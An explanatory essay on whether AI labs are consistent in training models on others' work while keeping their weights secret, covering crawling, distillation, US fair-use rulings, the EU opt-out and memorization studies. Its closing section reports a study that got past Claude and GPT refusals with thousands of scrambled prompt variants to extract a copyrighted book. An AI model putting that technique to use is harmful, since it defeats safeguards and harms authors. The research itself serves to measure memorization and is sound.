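# Training on Others' Work While Keeping Model Weights Secret: Are AI Labs Consistent?

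## What AI labs take and what they keep secret

AI labs build large models that write text, draw images or produce computer code on request. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. The labs train these models on enormous amounts of text, images and code that other people made, often without asking them. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three companies keep the weights of their leading models secret. Their terms of use also generally bar customers from using a service's outputs to build a competing model. Critics call it hypocritical for the labs to claim freedom to learn from others' work while withholding their weights and restricting training on their outputs. Defenders think that the labs' use of others' work and the limits they place on their own models raise different issues.

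### The path of one article

Anthropic and OpenAI collect web pages with crawlers, programs that automatically request pages much as a reader's browser would and store copies. Anthropic's crawler is called ClaudeBot and OpenAI's is called GPTBot. A newspaper can ask crawlers to stay away from its articles by listing the pages in a file called robots.txt, but the file cannot block them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) states that ClaudeBot follows such requests "where appropriate" and respects paywalls and password protection.

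A lab may also get the article indirectly. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies a large part of the web every month and gives the copies away. Its November 2026 archive contains 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the raw captures for that month took up 82.68 tebibytes in compressed form, and the plain text extracted from them took up 5.69, about 7% as much. Extraction removes the bridge article's photographs, layout and page code but keeps its words.

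The lab then removes duplicates, filters out unwanted material, and mixes the article with everything else. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists Common Crawl, collections from the code and data platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and other private datasets, chats from users who allowed it, text written by other AI models, and "acquired physical texts". Labs count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic says the text in this mixture totals more than 10 trillion tokens. The bridge article has perhaps 1,200, which is less than one part in eight billion.

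Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of the article, say "the council closed the", and the model's arithmetic yields a probability for every possible next token. If the next word in the article is "bridge", and the model gave that word the probability p, then the error is L = −ln p. A probability of 0.02 gives an error of 3.9, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.6. For each weight w, the program works out how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

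w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. In practice the program averages the error over many passages before each step, and it repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The bridge article slightly changes a very large number of weights, and every other text changes the same weights. Still, a model sometimes stores a passage well enough to reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Researchers call this memorization and disagree about how much of it occurs.

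The lab then trains the model further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing a text. The lab also adds safeguards, meaning training and filters that make the model refuse or block dangerous requests. Then it sells the answers. According to *mythos 5 just got released*, from the newsletter Natural20, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens a customer sent and $50 per million tokens it returned in June 2026, so a 1,000-token answer about bridge repairs cost the customer five cents. The article contributed to that answer only diffusely, by having changed the model's weights during training. The newspaper gets none of the five cents unless it has a licensing agreement with the lab. Anthropic confirms that it has some such agreements but does not name the other parties.

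### Why the file is enough

A model's weights are numbers stored in one or more files. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights through many layers, and converts the result into one token, then repeats the calculation for the next token. Many engineers can write the program that does this, and anyone with money can rent the machines. The weights are harder to get, because producing them takes data, computing and researchers' time. Anyone who has the file and a description of how the numbers fit together can run the model, or train it further, without the developer's consent or knowledge. The file is also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

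Some of a model's safeguards can be outside its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which are lifted in Mythos 5. Those safeguards must therefore be in the systems around the model, so someone who copied the weights would not get them. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026).

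All of these are closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on the model each considered its flagship in about May 2025. Five of them (Meta, IBM, AI21 Labs and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published that model's weights, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had not, though OpenAI has released the weights of another model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks developers who have released weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights want developers to give up that control, so that no single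 company decides who may use a model.

### What labs withhold and what they sell

A closed lab typically keeps secret its weights, its training methods, the amount of computing it used, and the list of works it trained on. Lawyers would call much of this a trade secret, meaning valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* lists weights, training datasets, optimisation techniques and internal designs as clear examples.

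The list of works matters most to the newspaper, and it is among the hardest items to obtain. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI no more than 3 points out of 34 each for disclosing what had gone into their models. Eight of the thirteen companies earned nothing on the five questions about the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test stricter by replacing or tightening most of their questions. But several companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The researchers cite copyright lawsuits as one reason for silence about data. Companies may also treat their computing arrangements as a competitive advantage.

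Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the web version of the same study, reports that the five open-weight developers as a group outscored the eight closed ones, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half. A reader can download such a model and run it at home without being able to tell whether the bridge article was used to train it.

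The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reviews the summaries the lab could find that week. Most developers acknowledged using Common Crawl without stating which of its monthly archives, and none named the specific websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions "technical documentation", "math sites" and addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. OpenAI describes some of the public datasets behind GPT-6 Astra in similarly broad terms, such as reference materials, scientific content and source code. By the later count in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found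 80 summaries and thought that 46 models still lacked one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Only one summary earned an A+ on both, published by the small French company Pleias for its models Baguettotron and Monad, so a fuller account is possible at least for models of their size.

The labs sell outputs, meaning the text, images and code that a model produces in response to a request. Customers pay by subscription or by the token and can do most things with these outputs, except develop competing models. Anthropic wrote in its June documentation that using Claude for this purpose "already violates our Terms of Service" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

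### Theft, training on outputs, and non-release

The word "theft" is most useful when limited to copying a model's weights file without permission, either by breaking into the developer's computers or with an employee's help. The thief then has an exact copy of the model and can run it the same day. News coverage and political speeches often use the word more broadly, for any unwelcome use of a lab's model.

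Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The distiller sends in many questions, saves the answers, and uses them as training text, as a lab uses the bridge article. No file leaves the lab, and the new model has its own weights. It imitates the old model only in the areas the questions covered. *Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that a company with a decent model may want only the few abilities it lacks, so it doesn't need to reproduce the whole model.

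Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through fake accounts, but still called the technique "widely used and legitimate" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). It is not always clear whether a model counts as distilled from another. In one unclear case, described in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a developer uses a GPT model to create examples, trains a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text, runs many documents through it, and trains a new language model on the result.

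Non-release is a lab's decision not to publish its weights. It takes nothing from anyone and requires no contract or court order. Some of the reasons labs give are commercial, since few customers would pay for a model they could download free. Others are about safety-based secrecy, which means withholding weights or information on the ground that release would cause serious harm. Someone can accept these reasons, and agree that breaking into a lab's servers is wrong, while still thinking that a lab should not forbid its customers to train on answers they have paid for.

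### The charge and the plainest reply

A lab that defends its use of the bridge article argues that the article was there to be read, that training extracts patterns and does not reproduce the text, and that the resulting model is something new. In American law this is an appeal to fair use, which allows some copying of protected works without permission and which courts judge by four factors. The lab relies in particular on transformative use, meaning copying for a purpose different from the original's, which favours fair use. The charge of inconsistency is that every step of this defence seems to work equally well for a rival who trains on Claude's answers. *The Fair Use Paradox* compares the two practices in a table and finds that the same arguments are available to both, including the comparison with a human student. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) charges that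 Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on American outputs.

The distiller can even claim to have behaved better in one respect, because it has usually paid for the answers by the token, while a lab pays nothing for a page that it crawls. If the lab points to its terms of use, publishers can point to theirs. Anthropic also runs systems that look for signs of distillation in its customers' traffic, whereas the newspaper cannot learn whether its article is in the training data. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post by intellectual property lawyers, notes Anthropic's warning that rivals can gain, in a fraction of the time and cost, what it had to develop itself. Authors and artists have been making a similar complaint to the labs about their own work.

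The simplest reply is that the lab trains on published work but has never published its weights. Anyone could read the newspaper's article once it appeared, so its contents were no longer secret, though copyright still limits what readers may do with the wording. DSHR's Blog similarly argues that web pages cannot be trade secrets because their owners have published them, unlike models, which nobody has published. On this view, a lab can train on published work and keep its weights secret without being inconsistent, just as a novelist can read library books and keep her notebooks private.

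This reply justifies keeping the weights secret better than it justifies restricting the use of outputs. Anthropic sends Claude's answers to customers, who may post them on public websites, where crawlers will find them. To forbid training on those answers, the lab needs another justification, and it relies mostly on the contract that the customer accepted. DSHR's Blog adds that the labs are poorly placed to call the mass querying of their servers illegal, because they gathered their own data by mass querying other people's servers. The reply also depends on the lab having obtained the book in an ordinary way, and thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading theirs in bulk from pirate libraries.

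Whether something was published has little bearing on reciprocity, the principle that those who benefit from others' contributions owe something back. A critic who accepts this principle can grant that the newspaper published its article and the lab published nothing, and still think the lab owes the newspaper money, credit or access to the model. A defender of the labs will answer that every newspaper reader benefits too, and owes only the price of the copy. The critic will likely respond that labs, unlike readers, take in the whole web and sell millions of answers.

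## When courts allow training on others' work

A lab cannot train on the bridge article without copying it. The crawler stores one copy, the filtering program writes another, and the training program reads from a third. In the United States, each copy infringes the newspaper's copyright unless the newspaper agreed to it or it counts as fair use. Copyright owners have brought dozens of lawsuits over AI training. Congress has passed no special rule for it, so judges apply the general fair use provision of the Copyright Act of 1976. Three decisions have shaped the law most. Anthropic and Meta each won on training in June 2025, and Ross Intelligence, a small legal-search company, lost in September 2026.

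### The four factors

A developer that claims fair use has to prove it, and the judge weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. The judge asks whether the copier did something different with the work from what its owner does with it, and whether the copier did it for profit.
2. The nature of the work. Novels and songs get stronger protection than factual writing. The newspaper owns its wording, but nobody owns the fact that the council closed the bridge.
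3. The amount copied. Labs copy whole works, which sounds damning, but judges also ask how much of the copied text ever reaches the public.
4. The effect on the market. Copying is less likely to be fair if it costs the owner sales, or licence fees that the owner could reasonably expect to earn.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. Judges also have to specify which copying they are judging, because a lab may copy a work when it acquires it, again when it trains on it, and again if the model's output repeats it. The copying can be fair at one stage and unfair at another.

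### Bought books and pirated books

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It put the scanned and pirated copies in one central library and picked books from it for training. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco gave summary judgment in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, deciding some questions without a trial because the relevant facts were not in dispute.

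Alsup held that the training was fair use. He considered building a system that writes new text a very different purpose from the authors' own, and he compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors did not claim that Claude had shown users passages from their books, which helped Anthropic's case. Alsup also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, since Anthropic had paid for each paper copy, destroyed it and kept one digital copy in its place.

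Alsup did not excuse the pirated copies. Anthropic had kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on, and each download replaced a copy it could have bought. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Alsup sent the piracy claim to trial and let the authors sue as a class, on behalf of everyone with a valid copyright in a book from certain pirate collections. It also reports that Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

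Alsup has retired, and his successor in the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the number of books at more than 482,000, of which authors or publishers had claimed about 91%. The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,110 per book before lawyers' fees. Some class members thought this too little, but the judge rejected their objections, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), which describes the deal as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone infringes wilfully, so at trial Anthropic risked damages of about $360 million to $72 billion.

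Anthropic paid this money for how it obtained the books. Alsup had already ruled that it owed the authors nothing for training on them. On his reasoning, a lab owes an author the price of one copy, as any reader does. If each of the 482,000 books had cost $30, Anthropic could have bought them all for about $14.5 million, or about 1% of what it paid.

### Market dilution

Within days of Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, also ruled for an AI developer, but for very different reasons. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, and PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that he therefore required the plaintiffs to win decisively on market harm.

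Their two main arguments were that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data. Tests had never drawn more than about fifty words of any of their books from Llama. Chhabria thought the licensing argument circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the law entitles the owner to charge one, and the court had yet to decide whether it did.

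He then described an argument that the authors had barely made, known as market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can write new ones in minutes, and anyone can publish them. Even if the new novels copy no sentences from existing ones, there may be so many that they take readers away. Chhabria thought that market dilution would hurt unknown writers more than famous ones, and that with proper evidence it would often defeat a fair use defence. Since these authors had offered no such evidence, he ruled for Meta. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the decision in a table of cases as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning "due to poor lawyering". As of July 2026 nobody had appealed the fair use ruling, and a trial on other issues was scheduled. The authors' claim that Meta passed on copies of pirated books to other people through its download method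 was still open. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains that neither side had asked Chhabria to decide that point.

Whether dilution counts as harm may be the most important open question in this area of law. Those who think it does can cite the statute, which requires judges to consider the effect on the "potential market for or value of" a work and does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. Opponents reply that copyright protects an author's wording but does not protect anyone from competition. They argue that every new novelist dilutes the market for novels, and that most novelists learned to write by reading other people's. Alsup took this view and compared the authors' complaint to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied that teaching a child does not produce a machine with which one person can turn out countless competing books.

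They agree about the facts here but disagree over whether a difference in scale can turn lawful competition into legal harm. Chhabria's discussion carries less weight than an ordinary ruling because it was not needed for the result. Other judges need not follow such remarks, which are called dicta.

### A rival that trained on its competitor's work

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw publishes court opinions, which anyone may copy, along with headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes, which its editors write. A company called Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with relevant passages from opinions.

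Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its program. Ross hired a company, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The program learned from these memos which passages answer which questions. The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the matching done by Westlaw's editors as well as from their wording. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that LegalEase had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt it.

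Ross's program showed customers only passages from public opinions, never the headnotes, and wrote nothing of its own, so it was not generative AI. Bibas had at first left much of the fair use question to a jury, but in 2025 he revised his opinion in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he saw no difference in purpose, because Ross had used a legal research tool's content to build a competing one. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he counted it in Ross's favour that the public never saw the headnotes, but thought its product threatened both Westlaw and a potential market in licences for AI training data.

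On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed his decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the case was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes showed a creative spark, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly with their owner. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it.

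The table shows which side each trial judge favoured on each factor. For Bartz it covers only the training.

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| Market | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

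In each case, the side that won on purpose and market effect won overall. The amount copied made no visible difference to the result, although all three developers copied heavily.

Five months earlier, the same appeals court had ruled on UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, including copyrighted technical standards that the codes make part of the law. The court held that UpCodes was probably making fair use of the standards, even though it reproduced them word for word for the public. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, and that the standards' owner had failed to prove that the site replaced its sales. Ross could not claim the same, having admitted at the hearing that, in a sense, lawyers get the same thing from its service and Thomson Reuters's.

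Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody can own the expression, because owning the words would amount to owning the idea. Headnotes seem to fit, since each states one point of law and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language. If the objection is right, Ross copied nothing that Thomson Reuters owned, and there is no need to consider fair use. But the facts weigh somewhat against the objection, because Bibas picked out the 2,243 headnotes partly on the ground that the questions copied from them differed so much from the text of the opinions. There was evidently more than one way to state these points.

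The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the decision reaches well beyond legal search. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents it as a warning to the labs. Labs often stress that their models do not show users the training texts, but neither did Ross's program. Ross, however, sold one product to customers of the company whose content it had copied, while Claude answers questions on almost every subject. The warning is strongest for a lab whose product does the same job as its source, such as a chatbot that reports the news, and much weaker for one that trained on novels and sells help with programming. The decision binds trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but the large cases against the labs are in New York and California.

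### The New York Times and the Justice Department

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. These suits and about a dozen similar ones are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 all sides asked him for summary judgment. His decision will be the first on this question from a court in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, according to the law professor Sag (2026), in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*.

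PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counts 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in every 830,000 chats. OpenAI's figure helps it on outputs, but does little to answer the publishers' other complaint, that readers who get their news from a chatbot no longer visit the newspaper. A chatbot can take a newspaper's readers without repeating its sentences. The publishers have probably brought better evidence of lost business than the thirteen authors who sued Meta, but outsiders cannot judge it because the traffic figures and revenue comparisons are redacted in the public filings.

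The book authors in the same proceeding also complain about how OpenAI and Microsoft acquired their books. The Authors Guild (2026) has asked Stein to rule that the companies pirated the books, copied them for training, and traded them with each other "as currency".

The federal government has sided with OpenAI on training. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, argues partly from national security. The department notes that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI to analyse information and improve weapons, and that foreign adversaries have similar goals. It argues that rules that make it much harder to build AI in the United States would help adversaries who do not face them. The department also argues that if developers had to pay for training data, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford it, and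 it does not want them to have an oligopoly on training. It adds that most of the money would go to old media companies, because they have published the most text, while small publishers can use AI to compete with them.

Both arguments depend on how much licences would cost. The department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible, but said that compulsory payment would at least hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. It also noted that the President has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, in which many owners negotiate together. A collective could charge developers a share of their revenue, which a small company could pay. Congress could also weigh arguments about weapons and foreign rivals more easily than a court applying the four factors, which can consider them only as a public benefit to set against the owner's loss.

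The department's legal argument is narrower. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to judge each use separately, so that copying inside the lab for training does not infringe merely because some output might. The department also rejects the market dilution theory. Sag finds this persuasive, and stresses that Chhabria discussed dilution without hearing full argument on it. The department's statement covers only training, so it does not defend piracy or outputs that repeat an article. Ross still cited it to the Third Circuit. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence. The court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department filed the statement.

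On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists who supports whom. News organisations, record companies, writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz back the plaintiffs. Technology trade groups back OpenAI and Microsoft, but so do the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. One brief, from the Creative Artists Agency and a partner organisation, takes no side but argues that training licences are workable, a question on which the Justice Department took no position. Several briefs attack the market dilution theory, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). On 24 November the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that the authors and the companies had filed their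 last briefs. Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing or ruled.

Outputs are the least settled part of the law. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics, and in October 2026 the judge held hearings on whether Anthropic's use of them was fair. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at one hearing she suggested that lyrics Claude mashed up from several songs might be fair use. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. Alsup did not face this difficulty because the authors who sued in his court did not complain about any outputs.

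### The European opt-out

The European Union decides most of this in advance. Its 2019 copyright directive covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns. Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for this purpose, including for profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable. A separate permission covers scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies, and owners cannot opt out of it.

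The EU's AI Act links this rule to AI training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. EU lawmakers intended the duty to apply to any developer that sells a model in Europe, wherever the model was trained.

In Europe, a newspaper's valid objection therefore removes the permission to train on its work, whereas an American judge can find the training fair despite the objection. A lab that expects customers to respect its own ban on training with Claude's answers has some reason to prefer the European rule, because both the ban and the rule let the owner refuse. The protection is limited in practice, though. The newspaper has to know about the rule and act on it, and it gets no payment if it does nothing. Its opt-out doesn't affect models already trained on the bridge article and may not cover copies on other websites.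 The newspaper also can't easily check whether a lab complied, because under the EU's template for public training summaries, developers are asked to list only the sites that supplied the most content, which may not include a small newspaper.

### What the rulings permit

So far, American courts have protected developers that train on other people's work for a purpose different from the original one, use lawfully obtained copies, and do not sell a substitute for the originals.

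The requirement of a different purpose is the best established. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about much else, but both thought that training a general language model easily met it. Ross lost largely because its use did not. A company that trains on Claude's answers to build a rival assistant looks more like Ross than like Anthropic.

Courts are less clear on whether a lab must obtain its copies lawfully. Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate wrong that later training could not cure. Judge Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of the training they served, an approach much more favorable to Meta. A careful lab will follow Alsup, since using pirated copies has already cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Judge Stein may rule on the question if he reaches the authors' piracy claims.

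The next cases will depend on what counts as a "substitute". Suppose a reader asks Claude why the bridge is closed and gets a correct answer in fresh words. The answer contains nothing the newspaper owns, but the reader may never open the article. On Alsup's view, this is not a harm that copyright recognises, but on Chhabria's, the defence could fail if the newspaper proves that it lost many readers this way.

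These conditions concern what a developer takes and what it sells. No judge has made fair use depend on whether a developer releases its model's weights. Meta had published Llama's weights and Anthropic had kept Claude's secret, and both won rulings that their training was fair use. An argument that labs owe the public their weights in return for what they learned would therefore have to rest on something other than fair use law.

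## Whether weights contain the works, and who can check

A lab that keeps its weights secret also hides any copies of other people's work that the weights contain. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*). Authors suing the labs have called models giant copying machines. Researchers with access to a model's weights can test both claims. So far they have recovered almost nothing of most books from a large model, but nearly the whole text of a few famous ones.

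### Measuring what a model has stored

Nobody can read a novel directly from a weights file, so researchers infer memorization from extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text word for word or nearly so. A short match proves little, because any writer will sometimes produce the same five words as a novelist. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompt also must not contain the text the model is supposed to recall.

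The standard test takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. One attempt is a poor guide, since a model normally picks each token partly at random. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation. If the model gives the first correct token the probability p₁, the second p₂ once the first is in place, and so on, the probability of all 50 is

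p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the model would recite the passage about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold on a novel published after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in the novel had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

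### How much text can fit

According to Meta, Llama 3.1 70B has roughly 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. If the model's general knowledge of language lets it give the correct next token an average probability of 1 in 8 in a text it has never seen, it would have to store another −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits per token to reproduce that text exactly. Storing the whole corpus this way would take 45 trillion bits, or about 5.6 terabytes, which is about 40 times the size of the model's file.

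The usable space is smaller than the file, because the same weights also have to hold grammar, facts and skills. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight by training small models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrived at about 0.8 in a different set-up. The table applies each estimate to the 70-billion-weight model, although the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion weights. A novel here means 100,000 words, which at 3 bits per token needs about 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes.

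| Capacity per weight | Total capacity | Share of the corpus that fits | Equivalent in novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 bits | 7 GB | 0.12% | 140,000 |
| 2 bits | 17.5 GB | 0.31% | 350,000 |
| 3.6 bits | 31.5 GB | 0.56% | 630,000 |
| 16 bits (the whole file) | 140 GB | 2.5% | 2.8 million |

By any of these estimates, a model can store only a small fraction of its training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, uses this kind of calculation to argue against treating models as copies. It estimates that a model with a billion weights could memorize about 450 megabytes, while the training text runs to hundreds of gigabytes or more. This is a good reply to the claim that a model contains everything, but a weak reply to a novelist who claims it contains one particular book, because 450 megabytes is enough for about 9,000 novels.

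Which texts a model stores depends largely on repetition. Training lowers the model's total error over the corpus, so storing a passage that appears on 5,000 websites lowers the total 5,000 times as much as storing a similar passage that appears once, and takes up no more room. The bridge article, at 1,200 tokens and perhaps a handful of copies, will probably leave no recoverable text. A famous novel is much more likely to leave some, because people quote it, pirate it and post pieces of it all over the web.

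### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose 100 books at random and picked the other 100 deliberately, including works by authors who had sued Meta. They calculated p every ten characters through each book, or about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. They also calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that fell within at least one extracted passage.

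Most models had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could be expected to recite only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and passages it had at least a 50% chance of reciting covered 43% of the book. It had also stored effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49%, compared with about 4% and 6% for similarly sized models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The amount a model memorizes therefore depends partly on how its developer trains it.

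Memorization varied widely among books by the authors who sued Meta. *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, had coverage below 0.4% in every model Cooper and colleagues tested on it. Llama 3.1 70B had stored most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to memorization claims, because each author would have to show what a particular model has stored from a particular book.

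Short extracted passages do not prove that anyone could get a readable book out of a model, so the researchers tried to produce one. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it repeatedly continue its own text, supplying only the chapter headings along the way. They used beam search, a method that tracks several likely continuations at once and ends with the most probable one. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers regard this as an extreme case.

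### Books in closed-weight models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to do the same with four commercial services in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers sent thousands of scrambled versions of the request, with odd capitals and swapped characters, until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These were the results for the first Harry Potter book:

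| Model | Requests needed to get past the refusal | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |

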